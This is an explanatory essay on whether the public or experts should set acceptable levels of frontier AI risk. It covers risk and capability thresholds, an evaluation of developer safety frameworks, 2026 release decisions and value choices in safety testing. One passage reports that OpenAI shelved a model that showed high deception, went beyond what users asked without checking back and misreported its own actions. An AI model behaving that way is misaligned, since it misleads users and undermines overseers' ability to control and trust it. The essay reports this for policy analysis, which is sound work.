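# Democratic and technocratic authority over acceptable levels of AI risk

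## What is an acceptable level of AI risk, and who sets it today?

An acceptable level of risk is the amount of danger that whoever has authority over an activity will let people bear in exchange for its benefits. Public regulators set this level for passenger aircraft and medicines. For the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, the companies that build them mostly set it themselves, one release at a time, and rarely state it as a number. Policy researchers disagree about whether that should change and who should take over. On the democratic view, the public should decide because it will live with the consequences. On the technocratic view, people with the relevant technical knowledge should decide, whether they work in a company, a government agency or a standards body, because only they can tell whether a model is safe enough.

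Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, test for serious dangers, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks on infrastructure, or acting outside human control. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that much of this danger could come from a small number of corporate decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a finished model.

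### Risk assessment and risk acceptance

Risk is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Suppose that releasing a model would raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by one percentage point. The expected harm is 0.01 × 1,000, or ten deaths a year. Estimating how likely and how severe the harms are is called risk assessment. Deciding whether the model's benefits justify ten expected deaths a year is called risk acceptance, and people who agree on every figure can still disagree about that decision.

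Every release involves both assessing the risk and accepting it, even when the company writes down only the assessment. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that, by deploying a system, accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. The company accepts this risk even if it never calculated the figure.

A risk threshold makes the acceptance explicit by stating a limit on the probability or expected amount of harm, above which a system may not be released without further safeguards. The best-known threshold is in civil aviation. In 1988 guidance, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limited failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to fewer than one per billion flight-hours. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, convert this into one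 catastrophic failure in 114,155 years of unbroken flying by a single aircraft. A fleet that flew ten million hours a year at exactly this failure rate would have, on average, one such failure per century.

Engineers estimate how often a combination of faults will bring an aircraft down, and the FAA sets the maximum acceptable frequency. Someone who cannot follow the engineering can still compare the estimate with the limit and ask why a manufacturer went ahead. Regulators in several other industries, including nuclear power, publish similar limits.

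### Why AI developers use capability thresholds instead

Aviation can work this way because engineers have decades of data on how parts fail, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. To estimate how much a model raises the risk of a biological attack, an analyst would need to know how many groups want to attempt one, at which steps they would fail without help, how much the model improves their odds at each step, and how often its safeguards would stop them. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of this kind highly unreliable.

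Testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating the risk it poses, so developers have settled on capability thresholds in place of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability that triggers extra safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI self-improvement, for example, is a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Such a threshold rests on a prior judgement that a model with this ability would be too dangerous without stronger safeguards, but it doesn't mention victims or the probability of harm.

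Koessler and colleagues propose a way to ground that judgement. A company would first define a risk threshold, for example that the likelihood of criminals using its system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. It would then map how the system's abilities could lead to that harm, find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the risk threshold, and make that level the capability threshold. Day-to-day decisions would rest mainly on the capability threshold, and the risk threshold would justify where it was set.

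Campos and colleagues describe the same structure as a relation between the acceptable level of risk, the model's capability and the strength of the safeguards, in which any two determine the third. A developer who names a capability and the safeguards that go with it has therefore already chosen an acceptable level of risk, even if no one at the company has worked out what it is. Campos and colleagues complain that most outsiders cannot tell what level has been chosen.

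There are respectable reasons to leave out a numerical limit. A company bound by one has an incentive to produce low risk estimates, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, and a precise limit is of little use if the risk estimate is a guess. Koessler and colleagues still want companies to write down a limit, partly because setting it in advance makes it harder for them to rationalize the risk of a model that is nearly ready to launch.

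Developers also compare a model with a baseline and consider only the risk it adds, which they call marginal risk. The baseline may be what people can already do with existing tools, or what competitors are doing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found clauses that use competitors as the baseline in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer released a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards, the added risk from its own model "would be small", so it might lower its requirements. If it did, it also committed to acknowledging the overall level of risk from AI and pressing the US government for regulation.

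One reason to compare a model with a baseline is that withholding it achieves little if the same help is freely available elsewhere. But small increases in risk add up. If ten releases each raise the yearly chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point, together they raise it by five points, without anyone having decided that five points is acceptable.

### The Seoul commitments

The present division of authority goes back to an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks from their models "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company could define its thresholds through model capabilities, risk estimates, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the system. It was to take input from trusted actors, including its home government where appropriate. But the commitments set no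 common level of risk and left each company to define "intolerable" for itself.

Companies carried out the commitment by publishing safety frameworks, which describe the dangers the companies test for and what they do when a model reaches a threshold. Twelve developers had published one by the time of Stelling and colleagues' evaluation. Six others that had made the commitment had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

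Companies that set their own risk thresholds can change them. Stelling and colleagues report that Anthropic narrowed the kinds of insider its security measures had to withstand one week before it released Claude Opus 4, the model that made those measures necessary. xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but dropped them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber evaluations. Some such revisions may reflect honest learning, but outsiders have no good way to tell without a published explanation.

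### What the frameworks contain

The evaluation by Stelling and colleagues, first published in December 2025, is the most detailed check on what these documents commit companies to. The team, from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas covering how companies identify risks, analyse them, treat them, and govern the whole process. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention it, to 100%. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for the other three areas, then two more reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

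Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, so standards that no developer has met only partly explain the low scores. But the benchmark is deliberately demanding, because its criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that had decades to develop their practices.

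One criterion in the evaluation is whether a developer consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators when it sets its acceptable level of risk. This criterion is more relevant to who decides than the overall scores are, but it carries less than one per cent of the total weight, so a company could get full marks on it and barely move in the ranking. The table shows it beside two neighbouring criteria.

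| Developer | Overall score | Defines an acceptable level of risk | Consults the public or regulators on it | Has a protocol for go/no-go decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| G42 | 24% | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| Meta | 21% | 28% | 0% | 75% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 8% | 0% | 75% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 0% | 75% |
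| xAI | 16% | 17% | 0% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 3% | 0% | 50% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | 0% | 50% |
| Naver | 10% | 3% | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 3% | 0% | 10% |

Eleven of the twelve developers score zero on consultation. Google DeepMind scores 10% for saying that research and information from industry forums inform its thresholds. On this evidence, no developer's framework records that the public, a regulator or anyone else outside the industry and its research circle had a say in how much risk is acceptable. The last column shows that most of these companies have written down at least a moderately clear procedure for reaching a go/no-go decision, but they say little about the level of danger at which they would decide not to proceed.

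A risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, but companies that describe unacceptable outcomes tend to give only the severity. xAI's framework mentions more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither company states what probability of such an event it would accept, whereas the FAA's limit includes one. Google DeepMind acknowledges a gap in its thresholds for misaligned models (ones that pursue aims their developers did not intend), writing that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria."

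A zero in the table means that a company's published framework does not mention consultation. Stelling and colleagues did not look at internal practice, so a company that scored zero may still have talked privately with officials. They scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 with a third version that moved away from promises to pause unilaterally.

The criterion on consultation comes from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, also of SaferAI, which is the basis of the whole evaluation. They define the acceptable level of risk, or risk tolerance, as the total risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. They write that, in principle, regulators should set it through democratically legitimate processes, as the FAA does in aviation. They propose consultation by companies as a stopgap until regulators do so. Koessler and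 colleagues similarly call regulators the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds. The later evaluation instead defines risk tolerance as the maximum risk that an organisation is willing to accept, which accurately describes current practice but is different from the risk that society is willing to accept.

### Two release decisions in autumn 2026

Two decisions from the autumn of 2026 show how this works when a model is ready to ship. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what a user had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain also said that it had done worse than its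 predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions during a task (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision. The standard was partly a comparison with a baseline, the company's own earlier model. It also concerned the model's behavior more than its capabilities, so the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework don't obviously explain the result. Any power to overrule the decision under that framework also lay inside the company, where a Safety Advisory Group advises management and a board committee oversees decisions about risk. A company needs nobody's permission to withhold a product, so outside authority would have mattered only if OpenAI had chosen to release the model.

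On 9 November, Anthropic released a new model in two forms (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users. Claude Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards and is for organisations that apply and pass verification. Before the release, Anthropic had to judge whether the model had crossed the higher of the company's two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

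A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding model, Mythos 5.1, defines the two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

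Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 also fell short of CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the new system card, quotes the main results. In one exercise, expert teams used the model to produce reports, none of which graders scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for those produced with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos. Anthropic also reported that the model still made subtle and pervasive errors of judgement, such as overrating the novelty of minor variations on existing work.

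The time saved had nearly doubled, but the feasibility scores stayed low and the errors persisted. Whether these results amount to replacing rare expert talent depends on how much weight each measure gets, which the definition of CB-2 doesn't specify. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision, though he doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. He also complained that nobody outside the company could tell what higher number would have changed the decision. That complaint seems fair even if the decision was right, because a threshold without a stated trigger lets the company choose the cut-off after seeing the results.

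Here too, one company held every role. Anthropic wrote the threshold, revised it during the summer, ran the tests and judged the outcome. The revision is recorded in the list of policy changes in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August. The nearest thing to an internal check, in the version of the policy that Stelling and colleagues scored, is a dedicated risk officer and a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board with some oversight. Whereas OpenAI gave up revenue by shelving Astra, Anthropic released Fable and Mythos and so accepted a risk on behalf of everyone whom a misused model might harm. Its staff may well have made that judgement carefully, but nobody outside the company had to approve it.

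### What governments can require or block

In 2026, the US federal government showed that it can interrupt access to a model already on the market. The Commerce Department had placed export restrictions on two earlier Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It lifted them on 30 June after a review of national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). Export controls let officials act on national security grounds without committing them to any general level of acceptable risk. In California, a law known as SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they handle models used only in-house. A developer that violates its own framework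 faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law lets the state hold a company to the limits it chose, but not set stricter ones. Neither the federal nor the California power amounts to government approval, a standing rule that a public authority must review a model and allow its release before it goes on sale.

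The European Union has broader powers on paper. Its AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, including models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Providers can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice, under which they submit their safety frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act as adopted in 2024 lets the Commission evaluate a model and ask for safeguards where it finds serious grounds for concern. The Commission can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. The Act scheduled these enforcement powers to begin on 2 August 2026. However, providers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, and each signatory to the Code writes its own criteria for when a systemic risk is acceptable. The company therefore still makes the first judgement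 about acceptable risk, which the Commission can then challenge.

### The two positions

The democratic position is that accepting a risk trades some people's safety for benefits that may go to others, and that the people in danger have the right to make that trade. On this view, experts should assess the risk, but the public should decide how much is acceptable, either directly or through elected representatives or randomly selected citizens.

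Advocates of technocratic authority argue that choosing sensibly between levels of risk requires understanding the tests, the safeguards and how both can fail, and that very few citizens or legislators have this understanding. They conclude that people chosen for their technical knowledge should decide both how dangerous a model is and whether it may be released.

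## Is the acceptable level of risk a matter of fact or of values?

Decisions about whether to release an AI model depend on both facts and values. If the acceptable level of risk were a matter of fact, the people who understood AI models best would also know best how much danger to accept, and that would be almost enough to justify technocratic authority. A researcher's opinion would count for no more than anyone else's if the question were purely one of values. A simple model of a release decision shows how the two combine.

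### A simple release rule

Suppose that a developer can either release a model or withhold it, and that the model is either safe or dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings a benefit B. Releasing a dangerous one brings a harm H, in the same units as B. Withholding brings nothing, good or bad. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, release has an expected value of

(1 − p) × B − p × H

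and is better than withholding when this is greater than zero, which means only if

p < B / (B + H).

The same reasoning applies to everyday choices. Richard Jeffrey's *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) gives the example of someone wondering whether the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating. He thinks it four times as likely to hold as to break, and he would dislike a soaking exactly as much as he would enjoy an afternoon on the ice. B and H are equal, so the limit is one half. Since p is one fifth, he should try the ice.

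In the release rule, p comes from risk assessment and the limit B/(B + H) expresses risk acceptance. H is partly factual, because experts can try to estimate how many people a dangerous model would kill, but they cannot estimate how many deaths a given benefit is worth.

Suppose 2% of models like the one in question are dangerous. A safety test catches 80% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 200 are dangerous, and 40 of those pass the test. Of the 9,800 safe models, 9,310 pass. A model that passes therefore has a 40 in 9,350 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.43%.

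Someone who counts the harm as 100 times the benefit has a limit of 1/101, or about 1%, and releases the model, while someone who counts it as 1,000 times the benefit has a limit of about 0.1% and withholds it. Both understand the test, and no further result from it would show who weighs the harm correctly.

But if 10% of such models are dangerous, a model that passes the same test has about a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, and both people would withhold it. If only 0.3% are dangerous, both would release it.

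| Probability of danger before the test | After the model passes | Harm counted as 100 times the benefit | Harm counted as 1,000 times the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.06% | Release | Release |
| 2% | 0.43% | Release | Withhold |
| 10% | 2.3% | Withhold | Withhold |

With this test, the two people's different values lead to different decisions only when the initial probability is between about 0.5% and 4.5%. Experts can also end a disagreement by building a better test. If the test caught 99% of dangerous models, the probability in the 2% case would fall to about 0.02%, and both people would release the model. Technical knowledge therefore matters a great deal even to someone who thinks the public should choose the limit. The initial 2% estimate is harder to improve because it has to come from somewhere other than the test, and AI researchers' estimates of catastrophic risk differ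 widely.

The rule is crude in at least two ways. It adds everyone's gains and losses together, even when some people gain and others lose. It also assumes that a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, and someone who believes nothing could outweigh human extinction would reject that assumption.

### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

The rule suggests a division of labour in which experts supply p and someone else sets the limit. This works only if experts can arrive at p without relying on their own values. Philosophers of science have debated since the late 1940s whether they can.

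Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot avoid making value judgments in their work. Many had already pointed out that scientists choose their topics according to their values, or that they have personal biases. Rudner thought these arguments weak, because a critic could reply that choosing a topic comes before the science begins and that a good scientist keeps bias out. He based his own argument on accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is part of the science itself. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

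Rudner argued that we would demand much more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people. He also wondered how confident the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had not insisted on a higher probability. Philosophers now call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

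The argument also applies to safety tests. When a developer writes in a system card that a model is below a capability threshold, it accepts a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. Anthropic did so when it placed Claude Mythos 5.1 below its higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons. On Rudner's account, somebody at the company had to judge that the remaining uncertainty was small enough, given the harm that a mistake about such weapons could cause. The same uncertainty would hardly matter for the hypothesis that the model gives good restaurant recommendations.

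Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values, and concluded that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. They should report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who must act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A physician wants to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian wants to inoculate a monkey. The evidence might be good enough for the monkey but too weak for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be too strict for the veterinarian. If the scientist gives both of them the probability, each can weigh the consequences for themselves.

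In the worked example, Jeffrey's scientist would report 0.43% without saying whether the model is "safe". Both people could use that figure but would act on it differently. Jeffrey's point also explains why the same test results can justify different decisions about different forms of access, such as Anthropic's open release of Fable 5.2 and restricted release of Mythos 5.2.

Rudner had anticipated the reply that scientists only assign probabilities to hypotheses. A scientist who reports that the probability is 0.43%, he wrote, has accepted the hypothesis that it is 0.43%, and must have decided that the evidence for this figure was good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This leaves it unclear what they are doing when they report one, which Jeffrey counted among the weightiest objections to his view. Among other difficulties,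 he admitted that the view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence makes a hypothesis probable, which he did not claim to have. It also bears little resemblance to ordinary science. Textbooks on electrodynamics, for example, present Maxwell's equations as laws, with no probability attached.

For AI, the practical difficulty seems more serious than the logical one. Jeffrey's division of labour needs experts who can produce a usable probability, but developers mostly report whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Katie Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. Capability thresholds illustrate this point, because a team with mixed evidence about a model must still place it above or below the line, and so must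 decide which mistake it would rather risk.

### Value choices inside a safety test

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) implies that even a developer that reported only probabilities would have made value choices in producing them. Scientists can be wrong when they choose a method, classify what they observe or interpret the results. Heather Douglas argues that if a mistake at any of these points could foreseeably hurt people, scientists have to consider how bad it would be. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats.

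Choosing a method includes deciding how large a difference between exposed and unexposed rats will count as an effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Missed effects lead to weak regulation and harm to public health, while false alarms lead to needless costs for industry. A larger study would reduce both errors, but Douglas cites a cost of roughly $3 million for a two-year study of just 200 rats. For a study of any given size, someone has to choose how to balance the two errors.

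Safety testers face the same choice when they set the score at which a test flags a model as dangerous. Suppose the developer in the earlier example could tighten its test to catch 98% of dangerous models, but the test would then also flag half of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, 4 dangerous and 4,900 safe ones would pass, so a model that passed would have about a 0.08% chance of being dangerous. The person who counts the harm as 1,000 times the benefit would now release models that pass, and so would prefer the tighter test. The person who counts it as 100 times the benefit would prefer the original test, because the tighter one blocks so many safe models that the lost benefit exceeds the harm it prevents. Engineers who choose between these tests therefore favour one set of values over the other, even if they report the resulting probability honestly.

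A dispute over Amazon's face-recognition product, Rekognition, was partly about where to set its confidence threshold. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the product to look for matches between arrest photographs and members of Congress. The ACLU reported false matches, 40% of them involving people of colour, and concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as law enforcement. Amazon's researchers replied that the ACLU had set a lower threshold than the company recommended for high-risk tasks, which produced many false matches. A higher threshold would wrongly identify fewer innocent people but miss more true matches. Someone could understand how the software works and still not know how to weigh these errors against each other.

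One of Douglas's examples concerns how scientists classify data. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study of rats that became central to the regulation of dioxins. Pathologists examined slides of the rats' livers for that study, another pathologist examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and a team of seven did so in 1990 at the paper industry's request. Each examination produced a different tumour count. The seven pathologists could not agree on some slides, so they classified those by majority vote. Their results contributed to a relaxation of the dioxin rules in Maine.

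Pathologists will tend to understate the danger if they call every borderline growth harmless, and overstate it if they call every one cancerous. Douglas supports hiding which slides come from exposed rats where this remedy works, but it could not fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers in other ways. Graders of AI safety tests also face borderline cases, such as deciding whether a model's partly correct answer about growing a pathogen would help an attacker. Developers can hide which model wrote the answer, but this won't settle how much credit it should get.

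Toxicologists also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, including whether dioxins have a threshold, a dose below which they cause no cancer. The lowest dose in the Dow study produced no significant increase in tumours, which could mean that dose was harmless. But with 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a one-percentage-point rise in the cancer rate, which would matter greatly in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

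A model that gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts has about a 60% chance of giving none in a test of 50 attempts. A clean result therefore supports different conclusions depending on whether one assumes that the model lacks the ability or that the testers haven't yet found the right prompt. Further testing can help show which assumption is right, but a developer with a launch date will usually have to choose one before the question is settled.

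Douglas says that wanting a claim to be true is never a reason to accept it, and that values matter only in deciding how to handle the risk of error. They have no such role if there is almost no uncertainty, or if a mistake would affect nobody outside the field. Some philosophers still reject her conclusion. Brian MacGillivray has defended value-free risk assessment, and Hicks, Magnus and Wright concede in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019) that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument from inductive risk, but they maintain that scientific work still involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

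Douglas's argument creates problems for both sides of the dispute over authority. It undermines the claim that experts can assess a model neutrally and then hand over the result. It also weakens the case for leaving every value choice to the public, because many of these choices arise during technical work, where outsiders never see them. A legislature could decide how many false alarms it would tolerate to avoid one missed danger, but it could hardly grade each transcript.

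### Questions that science cannot answer

Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, identified a different limit on expertise. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he used the term "trans-scientific" for factual questions that people ask scientists but that science cannot answer.

One of his examples is the effect of very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, slightly less than the yearly dose then permitted for groups of the public, would raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent if the effect is proportional to the dose. Researchers would need about eight billion mice to check this directly with 95% confidence. Even at 60% confidence they would need 195 million, so in practice they cannot answer the question by experiment, although it has an answer.

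Very rare accidents pose a similar problem. Engineers can estimate the probability of a catastrophic reactor failure by listing the sequences of faults that would cause one and combining the failure rates of the components. Weinberg mentioned an estimate of about one in ten million per reactor per year. He distrusted such estimates because the engineers could not prove that they had thought of every way for a reactor to fail. They also could not check the estimate by observation, which would mean running about 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years.

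The chance that a new AI model will contribute to a catastrophe is even harder to measure. Reactors of the same design run for decades, whereas developers replace their models within months. The danger also depends partly on what particular people decide to do. Weinberg regarded individual behaviour as trans-scientific too, because people vary too much for social scientists to predict what any one person will do. A laboratory study can measure how much a model helps novices with a biological procedure, but not whether a particular group will try to build a weapon next year.

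A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with those it cannot answer yet. The distinction matters for AI, where methods are improving quickly. Researchers may eventually learn to tell from a model's internal workings whether it is deceiving its users, so a regulator could reasonably wait for better evidence on that point. Waiting is less likely to help the regulator predict attackers' future intentions.

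Weinberg wanted scientists to say clearly where their knowledge ended and to bring discipline to the debate beyond that point. Questions that went beyond science were not, in his view, matters of pure opinion. He thought scientists often failed to do this. In a bitter dispute about low-level radiation, for example, neither side was willing to say that the question was unresolvable. He also thought the public had a right to take part in such debates, since the outcome affected everyone.

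Weinberg's evidence that participation improves decisions is suggestive at best. American reactors had containment shells to hold in radioactive material after an accident, while Soviet pressurised-water reactors had lacked them until shortly before he wrote. Weinberg thought the American emphasis on safety was an advantage and gave public debate some of the credit, but he acknowledged that an influential expert committee on reactor safety might also explain the difference. He also warned that public discussion could make every remote possibility seem likely, and that political pressure could force a decision before scientists had resolved a question they could answer.

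The release rule can't be applied if nobody can defend a figure for p. One alternative, from the statistician Abraham Wald, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the release example, this means withholding every model that might be dangerous, however small the chance, because the harm H is worse than the outcome of withholding, which is valued at zero. Jeffrey considered this far too pessimistic as a general policy. He accepted that maximum caution is sometimes wise but said there was no account of when it is. Experts can explain what each rule implies, but choosing a rule means deciding how cautious to be when the probability is unknown, which is again a question of values.

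### Reading acceptable risk from behaviour

Perhaps experts could discover the public's values without a vote. The nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr tried to do this in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, published in *Science* in 1969. He assumed that societies reach a tolerable balance between the risks and benefits of a technology through long experience. Comparing the death rates of established activities with their benefits should then reveal how much risk people accept. Economists call this the method of revealed preferences. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) contrast it with surveys, which ask people about their preferences directly.

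Starr concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as electricity generation. He also found that the acceptable level of risk rises roughly as the cube of the benefit, so twice the benefit would justify about eight times the risk. He applied the method to nuclear power by estimating that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station. If society had accepted those deaths in exchange for electricity, the same rate could serve as a standard for nuclear stations.

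If past behaviour showed which risks people accept, experts could measure the acceptable level of risk. *Acceptable Risk* (1981), a book by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues based on a 1980 report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, explains why it does not. People may put up with a danger because they don't know about it or have no affordable alternative. A worker who takes a hazardous job may need the wages and have no other offer. Treating that behaviour as consent turns past injustice into a standard for future decisions. Past figures also cannot show what people would want once safer technology becomes available.

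Fischhoff and his co-authors had a more basic objection, that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than accepting risks in isolation. A patient may accept a dangerous operation because the disease is worse, but would refuse it if a pill worked equally well. So there is no single acceptable level of risk for surgery or for AI. In the release rule, withholding has a value of zero only because the example stipulates it. If withholding a model meant leaving people to a competitor's more dangerous product, or losing a medical advance, the limit would change even though the model and everyone's values stayed the same.

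*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) also questions Starr's explanation of the behaviour he observed. It suggests that people may object to many involuntary risks because these risks are also potentially catastrophic or unfairly distributed, rather than mainly because they are involuntary. Death rates alone cannot show which explanation is right. A developer that wanted to apply Starr's findings to AI would need to know, because the worst AI risks are involuntary, catastrophic and unevenly shared.

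Revealed preferences are especially hard to interpret for AI. More than a billion people use AI systems, but this does not show that they accept the risk of an AI-assisted attack, because someone who stops using a chatbot remains just as exposed to attackers who use it. Applying the FAA's limit on catastrophic aircraft failures to AI would also need justification, since that limit reflects a choice about the benefits of air travel and the alternatives to it.

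Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, report that Starr thought a technologist's role in a democratic society ended with quantifying the effects of a risk, and that he regarded experts in decision-making positions as a sign of an autocratic society. Khlaaf and West, of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, argue that AI developers have now taken over setting the thresholds. Khlaaf and West want military AI to meet the limits that already apply to other safety-critical systems, partly because governments set those limits through elected representatives, regulators and consensus among experts. This process gives the existing limits a claim to authority that habit alone would not, but it doesn't show that they are right for a new technology.

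### "Acceptable" risk in European standards

The European Union's AI Act has made this a practical problem for engineers. The Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, education and policing. Providers of these systems must reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, but the Act does not define "acceptable" for each use.

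EU institutions disagreed about how to word this duty. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, compare the drafts then under negotiation. The European Commission wanted providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", with no mention of cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino called this unworkable because providers can nearly always do a little more. A company has to stop somewhere, and if it may not openly consider cost, it has a reason to disguise how it chose the stopping point. They preferred the European Parliament's draft, which included reasonableness and a comparison of costs with benefits, because companies would have to give reasons that others could examine. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design and development, and still leaves them to judge whether the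 remaining risk is acceptable.

Standards bodies work out much of the detail, above all CEN and CENELEC, the European organisations that write technical standards for products such as toys and electrical equipment. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Most providers of high-risk systems also assess their own compliance. Fraser and Bello y Villarino therefore expected the standards bodies to significantly influence what counts as acceptable risk in practice.

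Writing a standard for the strength of a cable is largely a technical job once someone has decided what load it must bear. Writing one for fundamental rights is different because people disagree about what those rights require. Consider software that shortlists job applicants from two groups of 100 people. In one group 60 are qualified, and in the other 30 are. The software shortlists 90% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in each group, so its error rates are the same for both, but it shortlists 58 people from the first group and 34 from the second. Equalising those numbers would mean accepting different error rates, unless the software were no better than chance. A standard could require equal error rates or equal shortlisting rates, and it would also have to specify how large a departure is tolerable. Mathematics can establish that the two requirements conflict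 here, but not which of them better protects the right to equal treatment.

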